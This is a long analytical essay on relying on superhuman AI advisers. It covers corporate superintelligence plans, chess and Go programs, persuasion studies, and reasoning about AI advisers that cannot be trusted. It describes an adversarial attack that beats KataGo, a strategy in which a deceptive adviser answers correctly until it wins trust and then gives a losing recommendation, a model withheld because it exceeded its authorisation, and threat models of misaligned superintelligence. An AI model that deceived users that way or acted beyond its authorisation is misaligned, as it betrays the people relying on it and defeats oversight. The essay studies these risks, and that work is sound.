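Some technology executives expect far wider access. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a July 2025 letter from Meta, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that everyone should have a superintelligence that helps them achieve their goals, be a better friend and become the person they aspire to be. It would know its user deeply, partly through devices such as glasses that see and hear what the user does all day. He contrasted this with a plan he attributed to others in the industry, in which superintelligence automates all valuable work and people live on a share of the output.

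The AI adviser Zuckerberg proposes would talk with its user regularly over a long period. Detailed knowledge of someone's life would improve its advice, but it would also make that person easier to manipulate, and Meta earns most of its money from advertising. Goldman's novice would want to know whether the company profits when the user follows the advice. A "personal superintelligence" could also be far more capable than its user and still be much weaker than the system Meta kept for itself.

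One safeguard would be for people to run the system on computers they control, so that the company could not alter or withdraw it, but the company would first have to publish the trained model. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. In Fortune's *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, Nolan (2025) took this as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases. Publishing a superintelligence would also give it to people who wanted to do harm, and nobody could recall it afterwards.

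In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay, OpenAI head Altman wrote that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, although most people were not yet "talking to AI all day". He proposed two steps, which are quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. The first is to solve the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to act towards what people collectively want over the long term. The second is to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. Users would have a lot of freedom within broad limits set by society.

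If the first step fails, the second would spread a dangerous system more widely. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz accused Altman of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when, by default, it would not be. Under Altman's plan, someone must also decide when alignment is good enough. A company that releases new models every few months would have to make that judgement repeatedly, with money at stake each time.

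Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, proposed a more limited goal in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025). He rejected building an unbounded, highly autonomous system and preferred systems that work on particular problems within set limits. His examples included an AI companion for everyone and a "medical superintelligence". Microsoft had already reported that an AI system correctly diagnosed about 85% of difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for doctors, though the doctors worked without colleagues or reference books. Such a system is superhuman at diagnosis but is not a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. In December 2025, Suleyman told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might escape its control.

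A specialised adviser, such as a medical one, is easier to test, because doctors can compare its diagnoses with what patients later turn out to have. But many decisions people want help with involve more than one field. Whether to have an operation depends on the medical odds and on the patient's job, family and fear of surgery. An adviser on the whole decision would need some view of what makes the patient's life go well.

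### Advisers on how to live

Philosophers used imaginary advisers to explain what is right or good long before anyone could build one. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth analysed "right" in terms of what an ideal observer would approve of. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent.

Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), applied a related idea to a person's own good. He imagined Lonnie, a dehydrated traveller who feels ill and craves milk, which would make him worse. A version of Lonnie who knew everything about his body and circumstances would want him to drink clear fluids. On Railton's account, clear fluids are therefore good for Lonnie, even though he craves milk.

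Giubilini and Savulescu (2018), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, proposed something like this. Their software would collect the relevant facts, apply the user's own moral principles consistently and recommend an action, leaving the final choice to the user. For example, someone who cared about animal suffering could ask which of two meals caused less of it. Lara and Deckers (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, worried that such a system would leave the user too passive. Their assistant would ask questions and point out factual errors and gaps in logic, leaving the user to reach the conclusion. This gives people more practice in judging for themselves, although someone who had to decide about a relative's treatment within the hour might prefer a recommendation.

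These proposals differ in how much authority the adviser has over its user's values. Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), questioned whether a fully informed version of someone would be similar enough to that person for its preferences to settle what is good for them. The same doubt applies to a superintelligence that tells a struggling musician she would be happier as an accountant. Even if the forecast is accurate and she would be glad after five years that she had switched, she might reasonably refuse, because the change would work partly by making her care less about music. Better forecasting would not settle this, but a good adviser could tell her that her values were likely to change and let her decide whether she minded.

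### Rationed access in 2026

AI companies already limit who can use certain abilities of their newest systems. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. OpenAI first gave Astra to selected organisations and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users within days. Axios reported that month, in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities.

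A newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not reach the public. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

Astra is not a superintelligence, and its release was much more open than anything OpenBrain does in 2027. Paying customers could use the company's flagship model, though it refused certain requests, whereas OpenBrain's customers get a weaker model. GPT-6.1 is closer to the story, because OpenAI had a newer system internally while the public used the previous one. OpenAI's reported reason was safety, which OpenBrain also cites when it withholds Agent-2. Outsiders would have trouble judging whether that reason was sincere without seeing the test results.

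Kokotajlo has since argued, in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), that AI companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained system, so that outside groups can check their work. The public would then know that the newest system existed and how it behaved in tests, though they still could not talk with it.

### Views on which the conversation does not last

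Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), expect that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, and so cannot choose what the systems will want. They compare this with evolution, which gave humans a taste for sugar because sweet food was rich in energy. Humans later invented sweeteners that satisfy the taste but contain almost no energy. Similarly, rewarding a system for pleasing its users might give it wants that have little to do with their welfare. A superintelligence with such wants could use the resources people need to live, and have no reason to keep talking to them. Friendly conversation beforehand would be weak evidence of its aims, because a system that still needed human cooperation would be friendly whatever its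 aims were.

Evolution had no foresight, however, whereas developers can test each new system, change the training and stop if they find something alarming. Even a superintelligence that didn't share human values exactly might spare people if it cared about them slightly, because leaving the Earth alone would mean giving up only a tiny fraction of the resources in space. *AI 2027* gives its Agent-4 practically no concern for humans, but its notes call it quite plausible that such a system would care about them to some extent. Much then depends on whether developers would act on a warning. In the race ending, the developers get a warning and carry on, though a story can't show how real developers would behave.

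In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues describe a slower process that doesn't require a hostile superintelligence. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI systems take over these roles, that dependence weakens, and people lose the influence that came with it. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, has less to fear from a strike. Each step can look sensible, since a company that waits for human approval loses business to one that doesn't. People might still have excellent conversations with AI advisers, but those conversations would have less and less effect on what happened. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, for example, American and Chinese delegates go through the formalities of a summit while their AIs steer the negotiations.

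People can hold power without being needed for their work, as shareholders and pensioners do now. Voters could demand a share of the profits from AI, and honest advisers could help them notice when they were losing influence and organise against it. But these protections depend on courts and legislatures. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state affect one another, so a loss of human influence in one can speed up its loss in the others. People would probably have a better chance of securing these protections while employers and governments still needed them.

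The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, along with strong public support. The ban would postpone conversation with a superintelligence, perhaps indefinitely.

A country that obeyed the ban might fall behind one that cheated, and during a long delay people could die of diseases that a superintelligence would have helped to cure. The ban also risks being circular, because scientists may not be able to agree that a superintelligence is safe until someone has built something close to one. Supporters can reply that much of the necessary research can be done on weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that methods tested on weaker systems would work on a superintelligence, and they see this as a further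 reason not to build one.

In July 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal that falls between a ban and a race. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China make a verified deal to prevent runaway self-improvement by AI systems. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade spent solving alignment and spreading the technology's power widely. Verification is meant to address cheating. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the two governments consider a similar deal in December 2027 but do nothing, because neither is convinced that the technology can guarantee the other's honesty.

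## Chess and Go: taking advice from systems that already play better than anyone

Chess players have been taking advice from superhuman systems longer than anyone else. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reports that by the early 2000s top players said they could no longer beat the best programs running on an ordinary PC. The best Go players stayed ahead of programs until March 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion.

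The gap is now very large. Players of both games measure skill with Elo ratings, in which a difference of D points gives the weaker player an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human Go player has exceeded 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, reached 5,185. A gap of 1,285 points means that the best human would win about one game in 1,600. The figure is rough, because programs this strong can get a meaningful rating only by playing one another.

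Chess and Go programs are superhuman at their game and have no ability outside it. A player enters a position and gets back a recommended move, a number showing who is ahead and a line of likely continuations, without any explanation in words. This is enough to decide games, even if the player doesn't understand the recommended moves. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) measured how much a player with the white pieces gains by secretly taking a few well-chosen moves from a program. With a win worth 1 point and a draw worth half a point, White averages 0.51 points without help, 0.67 with one move of advice, 0.77 with two, 0.85 with three and 0.91 with four.

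### Human and machine teams

For some years, people who worked with chess programs could beat programs that played alone. In "freestyle" chess, players may consult any person or machine. Two amateurs running several computers won a 2005 freestyle tournament against a field that included grandmasters with their own programs. *Playing Chess With the Devil*, a blog post about the puzzles this raises, opens with the writer's doubt that a weak player could help a strong one. A weak player could help partly by running two or more programs and choosing between them when they recommended different moves.

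This kind of help becomes harder to give as programs improve. If the stronger of two programs is right in 60% of their disagreements, a person who picks the right move 70% of the time does better than someone who always follows the stronger program. If it is right in 95% of them, the person has to be right more than 95% of the time, in positions hard enough that two superhuman programs disagree. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult programs for days before each move, the great majority of games now end in draws, so a human has little left to add. A person might still catch mistakes that all the programs make, and Go provides an example.

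### A weakness in Go programs

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* predicts that very capable systems will sometimes fail at things that look easy. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) found such a failure in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it learned to win by letting KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then slowly surrounding it. In Go, a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo keeps rating its own position as winning until it can no longer save the ring.

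The attack worked even when KataGo had time to explore up to ten million positions before each move. It also worked on other programs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the attack and used it to win convincingly against several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attacks to the program's training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested how well this worked. A retrained attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. In February 2024 the developer added positions from that attacker too, but a different attacker, which aimed for a larger and more oblong ring, won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version. KataGo explored 16 times as many positions per move in the second test, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Attacks on the undefended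 program had succeeded more often, which suggests that the training made attacks harder to find, but it had not eliminated the weakness by mid-2024.

These positions hardly ever occur in games between people who don't know the trick, so KataGo remains excellent for learning Go. This kind of weakness matters more when the person taking an AI system's advice has an opponent. Someone who asks a system to check a contract, for example, may be dealing with a person who has tested thousands of wordings on the same system to find a clause that it misreads. A superintelligence might have no comparable weakness, but nobody could have inferred this one from KataGo's overall strength. Humans can also see the failure fairly easily once someone points it out, which is a reason to keep human reviewers even when they are much worse than the system on average.

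### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

A player can follow a program's advice for years without learning why it is good. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the best human players could learn ideas that only AlphaZero had. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already shown that researchers could still predict many human chess concepts from the activity of its neural network. Schut and colleagues searched the same network for concepts that humans did not have.

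They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves, since an idea that separates two such strong versions is probably an advanced one. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations. At each position along the way, the activity in one layer of its network is a long list of numbers, z. The researchers took the line of play that AlphaZero chose and compared it with a line that it explored and rejected. They then searched for another list of numbers, v, such that, in simplified form,

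v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

where z⁺(t) is the activity t moves into the chosen line and z⁻(t) is the activity at the same depth in the rejected one. The product v · z measures how strongly an idea is present in a position, so the condition picks out something that the chosen line contains more of throughout. The reverse condition picks out something that AlphaZero steers away from. Many lists could satisfy these conditions, so the researchers looked for the one whose numbers had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most of them at zero and keeps the concept simple.

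To find the candidates worth teaching, Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. For a given concept, this student agreed with the finished program on the best move in fewer than a fifth of the example positions. They trained it on some examples of the concept, tested it on others, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

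They then checked whether each remaining concept was new to humans. They tried to rebuild it from patterns of network activity in grandmasters' games, then from those in AlphaZero's own games, and kept it only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always gave the better fit. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. At these rates, 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both tests.

The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first tried to solve a set of puzzles, positions that illustrated three or four concepts. They then studied the same positions alongside AlphaZero's continuations. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were, and the researchers had no descriptions of them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

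| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). One puzzle shows the difficulty they faced. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked an enemy pawn into advancing, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left a small hole near the enemy king. Because of that hole, AlphaZero could profitably give up its queen several moves later, which players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster was familiar with every part of the plan but not with the way AlphaZero combined them. One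 participant described a different idea of AlphaZero's as a useful move followed by a plan that was "not natural".

The evidence is encouraging but thin. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. The usual calculation, based on how much the results varied across the 13 concepts, gives a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is probably real but much less certain than they report. The grandmasters also had no comparison group, unlike the student programs, which were compared with programs trained on random positions. Some of the grandmasters' improvement may have come from realising that the puzzles had strange answers and looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it less likely with players who search for unobvious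 moves all the time.

If the result holds, humans can learn some of the knowledge in a superhuman system and apply it to positions they haven't seen. But the teaching depended on researchers who could inspect AlphaZero's network and pick out good examples, and on students in the top 0.004% of ranked players. The grandmasters could not ask AlphaZero why it had rejected the moves they preferred. Schut and colleagues suggest a future study in which players could try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies, which would be closer to a conversation.

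### Professional Go after AlphaGo

A much larger body of evidence comes from Go, where superhuman advice arrived almost overnight. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each one, they had KataGo choose its own move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after both. Their quality score is

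100% − (chance of winning after KataGo's move − chance of winning after the human's move)

If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the professional's 52%, the professional scores 97%.

The quality of professional Go play barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of superhuman programs in 2017. Players also began to depart earlier in the game from every sequence of moves in Shin and colleagues' database. Before the programs arrived, new moves scored 0.61 percentage points below familiar ones on average. Afterwards the difference was only 0.09 points, as familiar moves had improved by about 0.6 points and new ones by about 1.1.

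Several tests suggest that professionals had not simply memorised the programs' moves. When Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest still showed a similar improvement. Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21. It improved even on moves made straight after an opponent departed from KataGo's recommendations, where a memorised sequence would be no use. The rise in novelty hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database and dated them just before AlphaGo, so that a human move copied from one of those games would no longer count as novel.

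KataGo, which was used to evaluate the play, is closely related to the programs the players learned from, so some of the improvement could reflect a shift towards the style it rates highly. But those programs beat every human, so their style is probably also better Go. There is also evidence that access to the programs caused the change. Bilalić and colleagues describe a study of Korean players in the army who could not use the new programs. They did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. In another study they summarize, players gained about two percentage points overall in less than two years, and young players gained considerably more than older ones.

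Go players' moves have become more original compared with those of past humans, but also more like the machines' moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that agreement between human moves and those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero has risen steeply since 2017. In the 2016 match, AlphaGo had estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play its 37th move of the second game. Converging on stronger moves is good for Go players, but similar convergence on questions without a right answer, such as how to bring up children, could be a loss even if each person's adviser gave sensible advice.

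The programs also changed what the best players believed about Go. After losing 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo in 2017, the world's top player, Ke Jie, said that computers had shown humans to be "completely wrong" about a game they had studied for thousands of years, as *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports. A few months later, AlphaGo Zero beat that version by 89 games to 11, so anyone who had taken the earlier version's moves as the truth about Go would have had to revise their view within the year.

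In chess, by contrast, Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found mostly steady improvement over four decades, with no jump when neural-network programs arrived in the late 2010s. The youngest top players improved markedly in the late 1990s, when strong programs and the internet became widely available. One likely reason is that chess players had already been learning from increasingly strong programs for decades, while Go players had no useful programs until 2016. The record for the youngest grandmaster gives some idea of how much that steady access helped. It stood at 15 years and 6 months from 1958 to 1991 and has since dropped to 12 years and 4 months.

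### Deception Chess

All these players could assume that the program was trying to find the best move. In 2023, members of LessWrong began to test what happens without that assumption, in a game they called Deception Chess. A weak player faces an opponent who would normally win, with help from advisers strong enough to beat that opponent. The weak player should lose alone and win by following honest advice, but some of the advisers secretly want the player to lose.

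*Deception Chess* describes the first game, in which a participant called Alex A played against the program Komodo 12 with help from three advisers. Zane, who wrote the report, was the honest adviser, and aphyer and AdamYedidia were deceptive. Someone outside the game had assigned the roles at random and told each adviser in private, so Alex did not know whom to trust. Following the majority would not have been safe, because the deceivers outnumbered the honest adviser. When one deceiver suggested a king move, Alex and both of the other advisers objected at once. The second deceiver could gain trust this way by opposing a bad move that was going to fail anyway.

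One game, or even several, can't show how often deceptive advisers succeed. The result depends heavily on how large the differences in strength are, how convincing the advisers are, and how much chess the player learns along the way. How the player would have done alone also matters. If the opponent is stronger than the player, a loss might mean only that the player ignored all the advice. A loss to a weaker opponent would be stronger evidence that the deception worked, because the player would probably have won alone. Experimenters could also ask the player to choose a single move in each of many positions, which is quicker and produces much more data.

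Alex knew that some of the advisers were lying, had an honest one to listen to, and was dealing with people only somewhat better at chess. A person with a single AI adviser would have none of these advantages. Debate is a formal method of giving that person a second, opposing adviser.

A liar in such a game doesn't need to give bad advice often. If four good moves can raise a player's average from 0.51 to 0.91, one bad move at a critical moment can presumably lower it a lot. The liar's best strategy may be to recommend good moves for most of the game, become the player's favourite adviser, and then recommend a losing move.

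### What a track record can prove

The same strategy would defeat the evidence that Goldman thought might be a novice's best guide to experts, their track record. Suppose someone is 90% confident that an adviser is honest, and that an honest adviser always answers correctly. A dishonest one answers each checkable question correctly with probability c. After n correct answers in a row, Bayes' rule gives

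P(honest) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × cⁿ)

If the dishonest adviser recognises every question that people can check and answers all of them truthfully, c is 1. Confidence that the adviser is honest then stays at 90%, whether it gives a hundred correct answers or a million. If it answers 1% of them wrongly, c is 0.99, and the chance that it answers a hundred correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Confidence after a hundred correct answers then rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.037), or about 96%. The table shows how confidence depends on the error rate.

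| Dishonest adviser's errors on checkable questions | Confidence after 100 correct answers | After 500 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 94% | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 96% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

A long record of correct answers is therefore good evidence that an adviser isn't a careless liar, but it is no evidence against a perfect one, and the person using the adviser doesn't know which kind they might have. The record can even be evidence of dishonesty. Suppose an honest adviser gets 1% of questions wrong, while a dishonest one gets every question right to avoid being caught. The dishonest adviser is then more likely to give a hundred correct answers in a row, so someone who was 90% confident that their adviser was honest should be only about 77% confident after seeing that record.

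People can improve their chances by hiding which answers they intend to check. An adviser that lies in 1% of its answers, and can't tell which ones someone will check, is like the careless liar in the table. This works best if the important questions look like the routine ones. If a government asks a superintelligence hundreds of questions about tax forecasts and then asks whether to give it control of the power grid, the system will easily recognize that the last question is different.

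Records also take time to build. If an untrustworthy adviser would slip on 1% of checkable questions, it takes 239 correct answers to raise confidence in an adviser from 90% to 99%. At one important, independently checked answer a week, that takes more than four and a half years. AI companies now release new models every few months, and one model's record is only indirect evidence about the next, which may have different abilities and aims. If progress sped up as it does in *AI 2027*, people might have to decide whether to rely on a system within weeks of first using it. Testers can ask a new model thousands of questions in a day, but only questions whose answers they already know or can quickly find out, so a day of testing can't show whether its advice on a pension is good.

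An adviser's record of accuracy also covers only the kinds of question it has been tested on. KataGo had won an enormous number of games before anyone found the ring attack, and its losses to that attack had nothing to do with dishonesty. Testing an adviser on ordinary cases reveals little about deliberate lies or rare mistakes, so testers have to seek out unusual cases.

### Where board games mislead

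Chess and Go have fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can search for exactly what a player means by "the best move." But a person who asks whether to leave a job may not know how much security matters to them compared with interesting work, and the answer may change while they think about it.

Even in chess, the best move for the program is not always the best move for a person. AlphaZero's queen sacrifice is strong because AlphaZero can find the right moves afterwards. A club player who copied it and then had to continue alone would probably lose. Human players also consider whether their opponent is tired or short of time, as Schut and colleagues point out, while AlphaZero plays as if every opponent were perfect. Advisers face the same problem whenever someone else has to carry out their advice. A demanding exercise plan that would work for a disciplined patient can be worse than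 a modest one that the actual patient will follow.

Games also make it unusually easy to learn from an adviser. A professional can play a game in an afternoon, review every move with a program that evening and try again the next day. Shin and colleagues could estimate the value of each move because KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations from it under the same rules as the real game. Someone who moves to another country on an adviser's recommendation may need several years to learn how it turned out, and can't see how staying would have compared. The improvement in Go is therefore better evidence for fields such as mathematics and programming, where people can test suggestions quickly and repeatedly, than for most decisions on which they might want a superintelligence's advice.

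## The persuasion experiments of 2025 and 2026

In Deception Chess, the player knew that some of the advisers were lying. People who talk with a chatbot rarely get such a warning. Researchers have begun to measure how far a chatbot can change their opinions. In a typical experiment, participants rate how much they agree with a statement, chat with an AI system that argues for it, and then rate their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the average shift in agreement, in percentage points, compared with people who talked about a neutral topic.

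### What made AI more persuasive

In the largest of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the comparison group had no persuasive conversation. The study measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, so an effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved from 50 to 60, or that a fifth of people moved by 50 points and the rest didn't move.

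The researchers tried several ways to make a model more persuasive. For each change, the table gives the effect without it and how many points it added.

| Change | Effect without it | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| A hundred times as much computing power | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 8.6 | 3.5 |
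| Sending the reply predicted to persuade most (open models) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| The same method (commercial models) | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 8.5 | 0.4 |

Model size mattered less than post-training, the adjustments that developers make after a model has learned from text. The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o was larger than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers also developed their own post-training method for persuasion, in which a second model learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the software sent the one with the highest prediction. According to *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, this made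 a small open model at least as persuasive as much larger ones. A political campaign could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without help from a leading AI company.

Information about the listener made the models surprisingly little more persuasive, given how much people worry about targeted messages. The models had at most the person's initial opinion, their reasons for it and nine facts such as age and political party. The glasses in Zuckerberg's plan for personal superintelligence would record far more, so this result is weak evidence of how persuasive an adviser would be after observing its user for years.

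Telling the model to use facts worked better than any of the other seven strategies. Two popular techniques did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could: moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which campaigners developed for long doorstep conversations. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

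More claims also meant more errors. The researchers' automated checker rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was only 62% when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who began by disagreeing. It would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, about seven of them inaccurate (30%), compared with an average across all conditions of 5.6 claims, about one of them inaccurate (16%).

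The errors seem to be a by-product of arguing with many facts rather than the reason the arguments worked. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. AISI suggests a model eventually runs out of reliable facts and turns to weaker material.

Chatbots may be less persuasive on questions where people have firmer opinions. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in Nature in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. Most people have probably thought more about presidential candidates than about most of the 707 issues in the Science study.

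### AI against expert humans

The 2025 results did not show whether a skilled person would have done better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (2026), which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. A website randomly matched each listener with an AI system or a human, and the researchers didn't say which. In the first three experiments, the conversations were about ten British policy issues and typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with instructions to argue from facts. The comparison group chatted with GPT-4o about something neutral.

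| Human persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead over coached debaters comes from the coaching experiment alone, and the others from all three experiments on opinions combined.

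The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed in a four-round persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues for everyone, spent an average of eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

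None of the 275 laypeople and debaters individually had a larger estimated effect than the AI. The best, a coached debater, was 4 points below it. The AI was more persuasive on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger with listeners who had disagreed at the start and with those who knew less about the issue.

Go professionals improved markedly once they could study superhuman programs, so the researchers gave 43 of the debaters a similar opportunity. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the listener's opinion. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily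 be due to chance. When each group is compared with the AI in its own experiment, the gap narrows from 6.0 points to 4.1.

Eight hours is very little practice compared with the years Go players have had, but more practice might not have closed the gap. A debater can't learn to write several paragraphs in under a second the way a Go player can learn a program's moves.

### From opinions to donations

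A system that changes opinions may not change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by some of the same researchers, found that the approaches that changed opinions most were not those that changed behaviour most. In one experiment, the amount people reported learning had a correlation of 0.85 with how far their opinions moved, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and of −0.16 with changes in behaviour, which was too weak to distinguish from zero. Using facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting people to sign petitions.

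For the 2026 donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore changed the instructions, telling Claude Opus 4.6 to give concrete facts about what an individual donation to Save the Children would achieve. They compared it with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, each listener could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

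Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The 14.7 pence difference is larger than the 10.8 pence in the paper's first version, which Clark reported in his newsletter, *Import AI 462*. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more. But participants were giving away money they had just received for taking part, so the result is weaker evidence of whether an AI could persuade someone to donate their savings.

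### Claims, speed and accuracy

In the first experiment, elite debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds over each. The AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. To find out whether length and speed explained the AI's lead, the researchers limited some of the AI systems in the second experiment to roughly the debaters' levels. These systems averaged 55 words per reply, after a wait of about 92 seconds. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

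The limits also cut checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Listeners rated the limited AI almost 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they learned. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell a little over half as much. The limits therefore seem to have worked mainly by reducing the information in the conversation, and less by making the AI seem colder.

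The number of claims predicted persuasion well for both humans and AI. Across 13 groups of persuaders, it accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI and humans no longer clearly differed in persuasive effect.

However, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, apparently because listeners could hardly tell them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. Goldman warned that polish and quickness can mislead a novice judging experts, and a large number of claims may mislead in a similar way.

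Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument a particular listener finds convincing, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. If people respond mainly to the length of the list, an honest adviser could leave out its weaker points without leaving listeners less informed about what matters.

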